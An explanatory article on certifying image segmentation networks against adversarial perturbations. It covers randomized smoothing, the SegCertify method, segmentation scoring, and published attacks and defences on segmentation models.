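# Certified robustness for image segmentation, and whether diffusion models can help

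## What does it mean to certify a segmentation model?

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, car or lung, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well enough to be useful in driving and medical imaging, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a network label large parts of an image wrongly. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size can alter the labels it covers.

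Randomized smoothing, the leading way to certify large networks, runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. The guarantee depends on this noise, but the noise also makes the image harder to segment. Diffusion models, which are generative models trained to recover images from noise, seem well suited to this problem, and researchers have used them to clean the noisy images before segmentation. How much this denoising can help depends on how the guarantee works.

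### Images, labels and perturbations

A segmentation model assigns a label to each of the N pixels in an image. Modern networks use context from the whole image for each label, so a change in one corner can alter the label of a pixel in another. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) tested SegCertify, their method from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, on two datasets that later work has also used. Cityscapes contains street scenes of 1024 by 2048 pixels, with 30 annotated classes, 19 of which are used in the evaluation. Pascal Context has 59 foreground classes and one background class, which Fischer and colleagues excluded from the scoring.

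An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to make a model err. The usual measure of its size is the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a norm of 1.0 is just enough to turn a single value from black to white. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the same norm also allows a change of 80 grey levels (out of 255) in ten pixels, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000. A certificate in the l2 norm has to cover both changes concentrated in a few pixels and changes spread over many.

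### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

Most defences against adversarial perturbations are empirical. In adversarial training, the best known of them, developers generate attacked images during training and add them to the training set, then attack the finished network to measure how often it fails. A network that withstands these attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues list a series of published defences that later researchers broke with stronger attacks.

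A certificate is a proof that, for an image x and a radius R, the model's output at x + δ equals its output at x for every perturbation δ with norm below R. Testing the model against attacks cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such δ.

Some certification methods are exact, which means that they determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists within the radius. In 2019 none of these had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes), which is small for image recognition. Other methods are conservative, which means that they may fail to certify an input even when no such perturbation exists. Randomized smoothing is conservative, and its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%. But it scales better, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on ImageNet, the standard collection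 of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

The certificate guarantees that a label stays the same under every perturbation within the radius, not that the label is correct. A model that labels a pedestrian as road throughout that radius has a valid certificate for "road".

### Randomized smoothing for a single label

The method is easiest to follow for an ordinary classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. Call this classifier the base model, f. Take an image x and add to every pixel value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Run f on the noisy image. With different draws of the noise f may return different classes, so each class has some probability of coming out. The smoothed model, g, returns the most probable one:

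g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε is the Gaussian noise.

The guarantee applies to g but not to the base model f. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) illustrates the intuition. The boundary between two classes in f can be jagged, with thin spikes of one class reaching close to an image of the other, and averaging over noise evens out the spikes.

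Earlier researchers had proved that a smoothed model resists small perturbations, but with radii smaller than the true ones. Cohen and colleagues found the exact bound. Suppose f returns the class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A at x + δ for every δ with l2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, because half of all draws fall below the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674. As p approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit, though very slowly.

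Suppose the base model returns "car" on three quarters of the noisy copies, so p = 0.75. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17. At the same vote share, the radius is 0.34 with σ = 0.5 and 0.67 with σ = 1.0. The table gives the same calculation for higher vote shares.

| Vote share p | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
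| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class. It gives R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the simpler formula, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula in practice because they observed that votes outside the top class mostly go to a single runner-up, so the certified radius is only slightly smaller.

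The theorem does not depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size and architecture. This is the main reason smoothing could certify models that other certification methods could not.

### Why the Gaussian gives this radius

The proof considers the worst base model f that is consistent with the observed votes. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and we know only that f assigns label A to at least a share p of this cloud. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. The worst f assigns A to a region that contains a share p of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one.

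To make the new share small, the region should consist of points that are likely under the old cloud and unlikely under the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the two likelihoods at a point depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of δ. Distance in any other direction cancels out. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, in other words a half-space. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests, applied to the question of which cloud a point came from.)

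The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. The half-space holds a share p of the old cloud, so its boundary lies at a distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the l2 norm of δ, reduces the share of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example with p = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could reduce the share of "car" from 75% to 61% at worst, so "car" still wins. The share reaches one half exactly when the centre reaches the boundary, which is a distance R from x.

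This also explains why nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, a half-space base model fits the same votes but makes g change its answer. Real networks are usually more robust than this worst case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* tested attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They changed a correct, certified label 17% of the time with perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time with up to twice the radius. These rates are lower limits, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. The certified radius is therefore conservative for many images, but for about half the images it seems to be within a factor of about two of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

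### Estimating the vote by sampling

No one can compute the probability p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, Certify, has four steps.

1. Run the base model on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Run it on a large number of fresh copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and count how often the guessed class comes out.
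3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, using a standard interval for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson interval). The true p lies below the bound with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means returning no class.

The second step uses fresh copies because choosing the winning class and measuring its lead on the same sample would bias the measurement upwards, and the stated confidence level would no longer hold.

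The number of copies strongly affects the radius. Suppose 80% of the copies give the same class and σ is 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p is about 0.796 and the radius is 0.21, but with 100 copies the bound is only about 0.65 and the radius is 0.10. Even if all n copies give the same class, the bound on p is at most α^(1/n), which limits the radius to about 1.5σ with 100 copies and a little under 4σ with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018-generation graphics card.

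A plain prediction needs far fewer copies, but it also involves sampling. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the answer of the ideal smoothed model g, but can still push the vote so close to a tie that the sampling procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues note that one could guard against this by certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays above some margin.

None of these four steps uses the true label, so Certify can return a large radius for a wrong answer. In the ImageNet experiments with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the sampled prediction was correct for 69% of images. For another 30%, it matched the smoothed model's answer, but that answer was wrong. The procedure abstained on the remaining 1%. Cohen and colleagues do not report radii for the wrong answers, but any wrong answer with clearly more than half of the vote would have received one. *Provably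 Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies this to attacks by running Certify on an adversarial image to measure its strength. The resulting radius describes a ball of images around it that the smoothed model assigns to the same wrong class.

### More noise, larger radius, less detail

Since R is proportional to σ, adding more noise increases the radius as long as the vote share does not fall too far. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the perturbation, but it also hides much of the image, which lowers the vote share. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 moves a typical value by about 64 grey levels out of 255. Over a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels, this noise has an l2 norm of about 97, while the radii it certifies are below 1.

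On ImageNet, they trained a separate network for each noise level, using images with that much noise added, and measured the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

| σ | Correct, no perturbation | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
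| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, because no image can receive a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies. The lowest noise level is best for small radii, but larger radii require more noise, which makes the model worse on clean images. The choice of σ therefore depends on which perturbations matter.

The published drop is steeper for segmentation. On full-size Cityscapes images, SegCertify correctly labelled and certified 88% of pixels at σ = 0.25 (with a radius of 0.17) but only 34% at σ = 0.5 (with a radius of 0.34). Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the comparison on 200 images and found a fall from 89% to 41%. These figures probably overstate the effect of the noise itself, because both groups took a network trained with noise at σ = 0.25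 and ran it at twice that level, whereas Cohen and colleagues trained a new network for each level. Some of the fall is due to lost detail and some to running the network on images unlike any in its training, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributes.

The mismatch with training is a general problem for smoothing. Images with this much noise have practically no overlap with natural ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to classify them well. The developer must either train the base model on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did, or remove the noise before classification, which a diffusion model could do.

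Higher resolution eases the trade-off somewhat. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can have twice the σ and look the same after averaging. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that doubling the resolution allows a classifier to give the same answers with twice the certified radius. A segmentation model gains less, because averaging blurs the boundaries it is supposed to draw.

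### Scoring a certified segmentation

Smoothing a segmentation model produces a vote for every pixel, and the smoothed model abstains on any pixel whose leading class does not have a large enough share of the vote. SegCertify fixes the required share in advance as a threshold τ, most often 0.75, so every certified pixel in an image has the same radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and 0.34 for σ = 0.5. The output can therefore leave some pixels unlabeled, and the usual scores have to account for them.

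Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that are both correct and certified, so an abstention counts as a failure. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the region that the model assigns to a class with the region that truly belongs to it. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The mean over classes is mIoU. Fischer and colleagues compute the IoU for each image and each class, then average over both, and do not treat abstention as a class. The Dice score, common in medical imaging, is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two region sizes. For a single pair of regions, it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is never lower than the IoU.

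A strip of ten pixels shows how these behave.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | road | road | road | road | road | road | car | car | car | car |
| Output | road | road | road | road | road | abstain | car | car | abstain | road |

Seven of the ten pixels are correct and certified, so the certified pixel accuracy is 70%. The model abstains on two, so the abstention rate is 20%. Pixel 10 is certified for the wrong class, so no attack within the radius can change its label, and it lowers the score as much as an abstention does. Dividing by only the eight pixels the model labelled would give 87.5%, a flattering figure that a model could raise by abstaining more.

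For road, the output and the truth share five pixels, and seven pixels belong to at least one of them, so the IoU is 5/7, or 0.71. For car it is 2/4, or 0.50. The mIoU is the mean of the two, 0.61. The Dice scores are 0.83 for road and 0.67 for car.

Abstaining on pixels that the model would have mislabelled raises mIoU without changing pixel accuracy. Suppose the model had wrongly labelled pixel 6 as car and pixel 9 as road instead of abstaining. Pixel accuracy would still be 70%, because wrong labels and abstentions both count as failures. But each wrong label would add a pixel to the wrong class's predicted region, so the IoU would fall to 0.63 for road and 0.40 for car, and the mIoU would drop to 0.51.

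A certified mIoU higher than the base model's doesn't show that certification improved the labels, because the model may have abstained on pixels it would have labelled wrongly. This seems to happen in practice. On full-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, the noise-trained base model of Fischer and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.91 and an mIoU of 0.57. With SegCertify, the model abstained on 11% of pixels, but accuracy fell only to 0.88 and mIoU rose to 0.59. The researchers conclude that most abstentions fall on pixels that the base model would have labelled wrongly, or on classes that the evaluation ignores.

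The gap between 0.91 and 0.57 arises because large, easy classes such as road dominate pixel accuracy, while mIoU weights all classes equally. A model can have high certified pixel accuracy and still certify very little of the small objects in a scene, so readers need both scores, along with the abstention rate and the radius.

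## Why are segmentation networks as vulnerable as classifiers?

Small perturbations can fool ordinary segmentation networks for the same basic reason they can fool classifiers. Both kinds of network are differentiable, so anyone with access to the network can calculate how its output would respond to a slight change in any input value. In training, developers compute the gradient of a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to the network's weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

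Tiny changes are enough because an image contains so many values. Suppose an attacker moves every value by an amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε × Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th value. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is only ε × √(Σgᵢ²). A full-size Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values, three for each pixel. If all the derivatives were equal in size, the attacker's perturbation would have about 2,500 times the effect of a random one. Derivatives in a real network are unequal, which lowers the ratio, but this difference in effect is still the main reason a network can tolerate some random noise and fail on a perturbation nobody can see.

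Most attack research measures perturbations by the l∞ norm, the largest change in any single value. A limit of eight grey levels out of 255, usually written 8/255, allows every value in the image to change by up to that amount. This limit is not directly comparable to the l2 radius of a certificate, which constrains the perturbation differently.

### One perturbation, two million labels

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, but an attacker who wants to ruin a segmentation has to change nearly every pixel's label with a single perturbation. A Cityscapes image has more than two million pixels. The total loss is the sum of the per-pixel losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, which can conflict. Increasing one value in the input image may push one pixel towards a wrong label and another back towards the right one. The attacker has to trade off these effects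 because each value can change by only a limited amount.

This makes a complete attack harder to find, but many harmful attacks are not complete. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes early perturbations that removed the pedestrians from segmentations of road scenes. The perturbations also worked on images the attackers had not used to compute them.

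Attackers also benefit from each output pixel's wide receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its label. They can try to relabel a pedestrian by changing only the sky or the road. Attacks that alter only a small patch of the image exploit the same dependence.

### The first attacks

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats every pixel as a separate target. Its attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns each pixel a wrong class, subtracts that class's score from the right class's score, and sums the differences over all pixels. Reducing this sum pushes all the pixels towards their wrong classes at once. DAG drops a pixel from the sum once it is misclassified, so the remaining steps concentrate on the pixels that are still classified correctly.

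This attack reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG, a standard network of the time, from 65.5% to 4.1% on 736 images from Pascal VOC, a collection of internet photographs with 21 classes. The root-mean-square change was about 0.7 grey levels per pixel. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, the mIoU returned to 65.5%. The damage therefore came from the direction of the change rather than its size, as the calculation above would suggest.

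They also tried the perturbations on other networks, and the effect depended on the backbone, the part of a network that extracts features and usually comes from an image classifier. Perturbations computed on FCN-VGG reduced DeepLab's mIoU from 71% to 45% when it had the same VGG backbone, but only from 76% to 74% when it had a ResNet backbone. So an attacker who doesn't know the network is much weaker, at least with this method. Keeping a network secret is still not a dependable defence, because later researchers found ways to make perturbations transfer better, as Gu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *SegPGD* (2022).

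*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes with perturbations of 0.25 to 32 grey levels. It measured robustness as the share of its clean-image IoU that a network kept under attack. Networks with ResNet backbones were generally more robust than those with older VGG backbones. The number of parameters predicted robustness poorly, since E-Net (1.5 MB of parameters) was often about as robust as Dilated-Net (513 MB). Networks that scored higher on clean images tended to be more robust, although PSPNet, which scored highest, was less robust than a version of DeepLab that processes each image at three resolutions. At 0.25 grey levels, a change that usually disappears when the image is rounded to whole levels, every network lost at least 9% of its IoU.

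Using several resolutions seems to help because perturbations are specific to the scale at which the attacker computes them. A perturbation of eight grey levels computed on DeepLab at half resolution did not change the network's IoU at full resolution, while one computed at full resolution reduced it to 16% of its original value. But an attacker can compute a perturbation for all three resolutions together, and doing so reduced the multiscale network's IoU to 22% of its original value.

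### Why attacks borrowed from classification understate the danger

Arnab and colleagues used attacks designed for classifiers, with few steps (ten for a perturbation of up to eight grey levels) and the usual cross-entropy loss. For one pixel, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. For a classifier, a higher loss means an error is more likely. In segmentation, the total loss can keep rising without any new errors, because it also rises when p falls further at pixels that are already misclassified.

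Those pixels also dominate the gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proves that, under cross-entropy, a pixel's pull on the perturbation grows as p, the probability given to the right class, falls. It also proposes losses without this property. The table shows the effect for two classes, with pull measured as the size of the derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to the score of the right class. Values are comparable only within a column.

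| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (right, confident) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 (right, doubtful) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 (wrong, confident) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

Under cross-entropy, a pixel that is already badly misclassified contributes ten times as much to the attack's gradient as a pixel whose label the attack has yet to change. Masked cross-entropy leaves out misclassified pixels, but they can then return to the correct label. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, gradually reduces the influence of misclassified pixels.

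SegPGD, Gu and colleagues' attack, deals with the same problem by reweighting pixels. PGD (projected gradient descent), the standard attack on classifiers, repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and clips the total change to the allowed size. SegPGD gives all the weight to correctly labelled pixels at first, then shifts some of it to mislabelled ones until both groups count almost equally. By the end most pixels are mislabelled, and the attack mainly has to keep them that way. On Cityscapes, 100 steps of SegPGD brought the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet close to zero. CosPGD, from 2023, combines cross-entropy with a measure of similarity between the prediction and the true labels.

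Croce and colleagues combine three attacks into an ensemble called SEA and keep the worst result. Two of them target pixel accuracy, using the masked and the Jensen–Shannon loss. The third targets mIoU, which is hard to attack directly because it depends on all the test images. But the IoU of a class cannot exceed the share of that class's pixels that the network labels correctly, since the IoU has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large. The third attack therefore lowers this share for every class, by giving each pixel a weight inversely proportional to how common its class is. Against one robust network at 12 grey levels, which attack was stronger depended on the metric. The unweighted masked attack left a pixel accuracy of 32% and an mIoU of 10%, and the weighted one left 37% and 7%.

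SEA was tested on a modern network with ordinary training, a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone. It reduced the network's pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC from 93% on clean images to 70% at a quarter of a grey level, 31% at half a level and 5% at one level. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary ImageNet classifiers also fail at one grey level. The competition between pixels makes the attack harder to compute, but it does not seem to protect the network much.

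### The smallest perturbation that ruins a segmentation

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure robustness. The first, used by SegPGD and SEA, is to fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most damage it can do to the output. The second is to fix the amount of damage and look for the smallest perturbation that can cause it.

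*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) takes the second approach and defines success as a wrong label on at least 99% of the pixels. Its attack, ALMA prox, treats each pixel as a separate constraint with its own penalty, which goes up or down depending on how far the pixel is from being mislabelled. It also sets aside the most resistant pixels, up to the permitted 1%, so that they don't force the whole perturbation to grow. The attack then looks for the perturbation with the smallest l∞ norm that satisfies the remaining constraints.

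The table gives the median perturbation, in grey levels, for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes. An attack that failed on an image counts as 255.

| Attack | Median size |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 40 steps | 255 |
| DAG (2017) | about 6 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 |

PGD, the standard attack on classifiers, failed on at least half the images, so someone who had tested the network only with PGD might have called it robust. ALMA prox succeeded on every image using perturbations smaller than 0.55 grey levels. At that size the network's mIoU was 2.1%, whereas Arnab and colleagues had reported about 50% at one grey level. The two groups tested different networks, so the attack may not explain the whole gap, but Rony and colleagues conclude that the earlier study largely overestimated robustness. SegFormer, which uses the newer transformer architecture, was hardly more robust, with a median perturbation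 of 0.33 grey levels.

Saving an image with ordinary 8-bit values removes any perturbation below half a grey level, which Rony and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. These results therefore measure the network's sensitivity, but the attacks would not survive being saved this way. Making an attack less conspicuous, by replacing the true segmentation of a Cityscapes image with a plausible but false street layout, required a median perturbation of 1.15 grey levels, nearly five times as much as just making the labels wrong.

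### Defences under stronger tests

One type of defence processes the image before segmentation to try to destroy the perturbation. Arnab and colleagues tried randomised JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, all of which helped substantially against an attacker who didn't know about the processing. When they computed perturbations from the gradient averaged over random draws of the processing step, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and the other two didn't help at all. Croce and colleagues raise the same doubt about published defences that remove the perturbation with a denoising network or filter, because these had been tested only with weak attacks and similar defences for classifiers had failed under stronger ones.

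Adversarial training has done better, though not at first. Computing a k-step attack for each training image multiplies the computation needed for training by about k + 1. The first method designed for segmentation, DDC-AT, used attacks of only a few steps and mixed attacked and clean images in equal parts. The resulting networks appeared robust and were almost as accurate on clean images as ordinary networks. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found this suspicious because robust classifiers normally lose some accuracy on clean images.

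Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 supposedly robust networks. They ran ten attacks on each image, including ALMA prox, DAG, the SEA attacks and two of their own, and kept the most damaging result. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, with perturbations of up to eight grey levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
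| Ordinary | 93% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| DDC-AT, half attacked images | 93% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| PGD, half attacked images | 93% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked images | 92% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| PGD, only attacked images | 84% | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| SegPGD, only attacked images | 83% | 70% | 31% | 20% |

When half the training images were clean, almost no pixels kept their correct label under attack. Training only on attacked images produced some robustness but halved the mIoU on clean images. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) had already found that robustness requires training only on attacked images and that this lowers accuracy.

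When retested, these networks scored far below their published results. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17% at eight grey levels on Pascal VOC for a PSPNet trained with half its images attacked by SegPGD, but they had tested it with 100 steps of the same attack. Halmosi and colleagues retrained the network, since the original was not public, and their copy kept an mIoU of 0.02%. Croce and colleagues found that a DDC-AT network with 93% clean accuracy on Pascal VOC kept 7.1% at two grey levels under CosPGD, 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. Rony and colleagues tested DDC-AT on Cityscapes by measuring the smallest perturbation that ruins the output. The median was 17 grey levels with the DAG attack but only 0.8 with ALMA prox.

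Croce and colleagues also found a training method, PIR-AT, that works much better. Instead of the usual backbone trained on ordinary ImageNet images, it starts from one that has already been adversarially trained as a classifier, then continues training on attacked segmentation images. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training data, accuracy at four grey levels was 3% with an ordinary backbone and 87% with a robust one. With five steps, PIR-AT reached 72% at eight grey levels, and its clean accuracy was only 0.7 points below that of an ordinary network. Robustness is still modest on ADE20K, a harder dataset of varied scenes, where the same approach gave an accuracy of 71% on clean images, 56% at four grey levels and 26% at eight. The mIoU at eight grey levels was only 5%.

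### What the averages hide

Large, easy regions also dominate pixel accuracy under attack. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, a PSPNet trained only on attacked Pascal VOC images had 46% accuracy under attack, but only 9% when they left out the background pixels.

The usual mIoU has a related weakness, because it pools the pixels of each class over the whole test set before computing the overlap. Suppose one image contains a car of 10,000 pixels, which the network still labels correctly under attack, and another contains a car of 100 pixels, which it misses completely. The pooled IoU for cars is 99%, but averaging the IoUs of the two images gives 50%. Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting both. Of the networks they examined, those from Croce and colleagues had the highest accuracy under attack, but even these were vulnerable by the image-wise average. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that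 these networks are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In a street scene, the small objects include distant pedestrians and traffic signs, so missing them is a serious weakness even in a model with a good overall score.

### Promptable models and the state of the evidence

All the networks above choose from a fixed list of classes. With Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, a user marks a point or a box, and the network outlines the object there without naming it. The studies by Rony, Croce, Halmosi and their colleagues do not include such promptable models, so their results don't show how robust Segment Anything is. The same cause of vulnerability does apply, since Segment Anything is also differentiable and an attacker with access to it can follow the gradient of the predicted outline with respect to the image.

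The attacker's task is somewhat different, however. If the prompt is known, the network makes only a yes-or-no decision at each pixel, and hiding one object might be enough. If the prompt is unknown, the perturbation might need to be larger because it has to work for many possible points and boxes, much as an attack on a randomised defence has to work for many random draws. Training on a very large set of images is not by itself a reason to expect robustness, because ordinary networks with high accuracy on clean images have failed completely under attack.

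Researchers have studied the robustness of segmentation networks less than that of classifiers. In 2025, Massena and colleagues still described it as relatively underexplored and noted that it has no agreed definition.

### Why falling scores lead to certificates

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower it further. For the same PIR-AT network on Pascal VOC at 12 grey levels, this bound was 57% under CosPGD, 45% under SegPGD and 28% under SEA. Worst-case accuracy may be lower than 28%, since Croce and colleagues warn that SEA relies entirely on gradients and may overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are uninformative.

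Adversarial training offers no guarantee against such surprises, as Fischer and colleagues point out. A smoothed model's certified pixel accuracy is a lower bound, at the stated confidence, on its accuracy under any attack within the radius, including future ones.

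## How is a guarantee for one label extended to millions of pixels?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a certified radius for one label, but a full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 labels, one for each pixel. The theorem applies to each label separately. However, each vote share is estimated from samples, and among two million estimates some will be badly wrong by chance. Fischer and colleagues designed SegCertify to handle these errors, after working out why two simpler approaches fail.

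### Two direct approaches

One way to reuse the theorem is to treat the whole segmentation as a single class, so that two noisy copies agree only if every pixel gets the same label in both. Fischer and colleagues call this JointClass. It is mathematically sound, but no segmentation is likely to win more than half the vote. Suppose each pixel departs from its usual label on just one noisy copy in a million, independently of the others. The network then produces the usual segmentation on only about 12% of copies. Errors in a real network cluster together, which raises this share, but pixels on the border between two objects change label far more often than once in a million copies.

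The alternative, IndivClass, runs Certify on each pixel and takes the smallest radius as the radius for the whole image. Each run of the network produces a vote for every pixel, so certifying two million pixels doesn't take two million times the work. But a single pixel without a clear majority makes the method abstain on the whole image. Even a pixel whose leading class has 51% of the vote limits the image's radius to 0.006 at σ = 0.25.

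IndivClass also accumulates statistical errors. Certify returns an invalid radius with a probability of up to α = 0.001, which is acceptable for one label. Over a Cityscapes image, this allows an average of up to 2,097 invalid certificates. Dividing α by the number of pixels restores 99.9% confidence that all the certificates in the image are valid, but each pixel then needs much stronger evidence, which requires more noisy copies. Massena and colleagues identify the number of samples as the obstacle to applying smoothing naively.

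Fischer and colleagues showed both problems in a simulation with 100 components (stand-ins for pixels) and two classes. The base model was wrong with probability γ on 99 of the components and 5γ on the remaining one. JointClass failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. At γ = 0.01, all 100 components are right together only 35% of the time. IndivClass worked until the one bad component no longer had a provable majority, then failed completely. SegCertify abstained only on the components it couldn't certify.

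### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify abstains on unstable pixels individually and certifies the rest. Its inputs are a base model f, an image x, a noise level σ, a threshold τ between one half and one, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and an error rate α for the whole image.

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of the image (10 in the experiments on photographs), and take the most frequent class at each pixel as the guess for that pixel.
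2. Run f on n fresh copies, 100 in the basic setting, and count how many of them give the guessed class at each pixel.
3. Compute a p-value for each pixel with a one-sided binomial test. This is the probability of a count at least this high if the true share of the guessed class were exactly τ, so a small p-value is evidence that the share is above τ.
4. Apply a multiple-testing correction to all the p-values together. It picks out the pixels with strong enough evidence to keep the chance of even one false certificate in the image below α.
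5. Return the guessed class for those pixels and abstain on all the others.
6. Return a single radius for every labelled pixel, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

The second sample has to be fresh for the same reason as in Certify. A wrong guess in step 1 leaves the pixel without a label but doesn't weaken the guarantee. If another class leads the vote, the guessed class has at most half of the votes, which is no more than τ, so the test should reject it. Ten copies are enough for guessing because nearly all copies agree on the pixels that pass the test.

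Using one radius for all pixels discards some information. At σ = 0.25, a pixel with a vote share of 0.99 could have a radius of 0.58, but with a threshold of τ = 0.75 it gets 0.17, the same as a pixel barely above the threshold. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the fixed threshold as a more conservative definition of smoothing, which makes a guarantee for the whole image possible.

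### The theorem and its proof

Let I be the set of pixels where the leading class has a true vote share above τ. The theorem states that the smoothed model gives every pixel in I the same label at x + δ as at x, for every perturbation δ with l2 norm at most σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) later reused the theorem to certify explanations instead of segmentations.

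The proof treats each pixel in I separately. The segmentation network's output at a single pixel is one label per image, so for that pixel the network is an ordinary classifier. Its leading class has a share above τ, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem with p = τ gives the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), which is the same for every pixel in I. Each guarantee covers every perturbation within this radius, so they all hold at once for any such perturbation, however many pixels there are.

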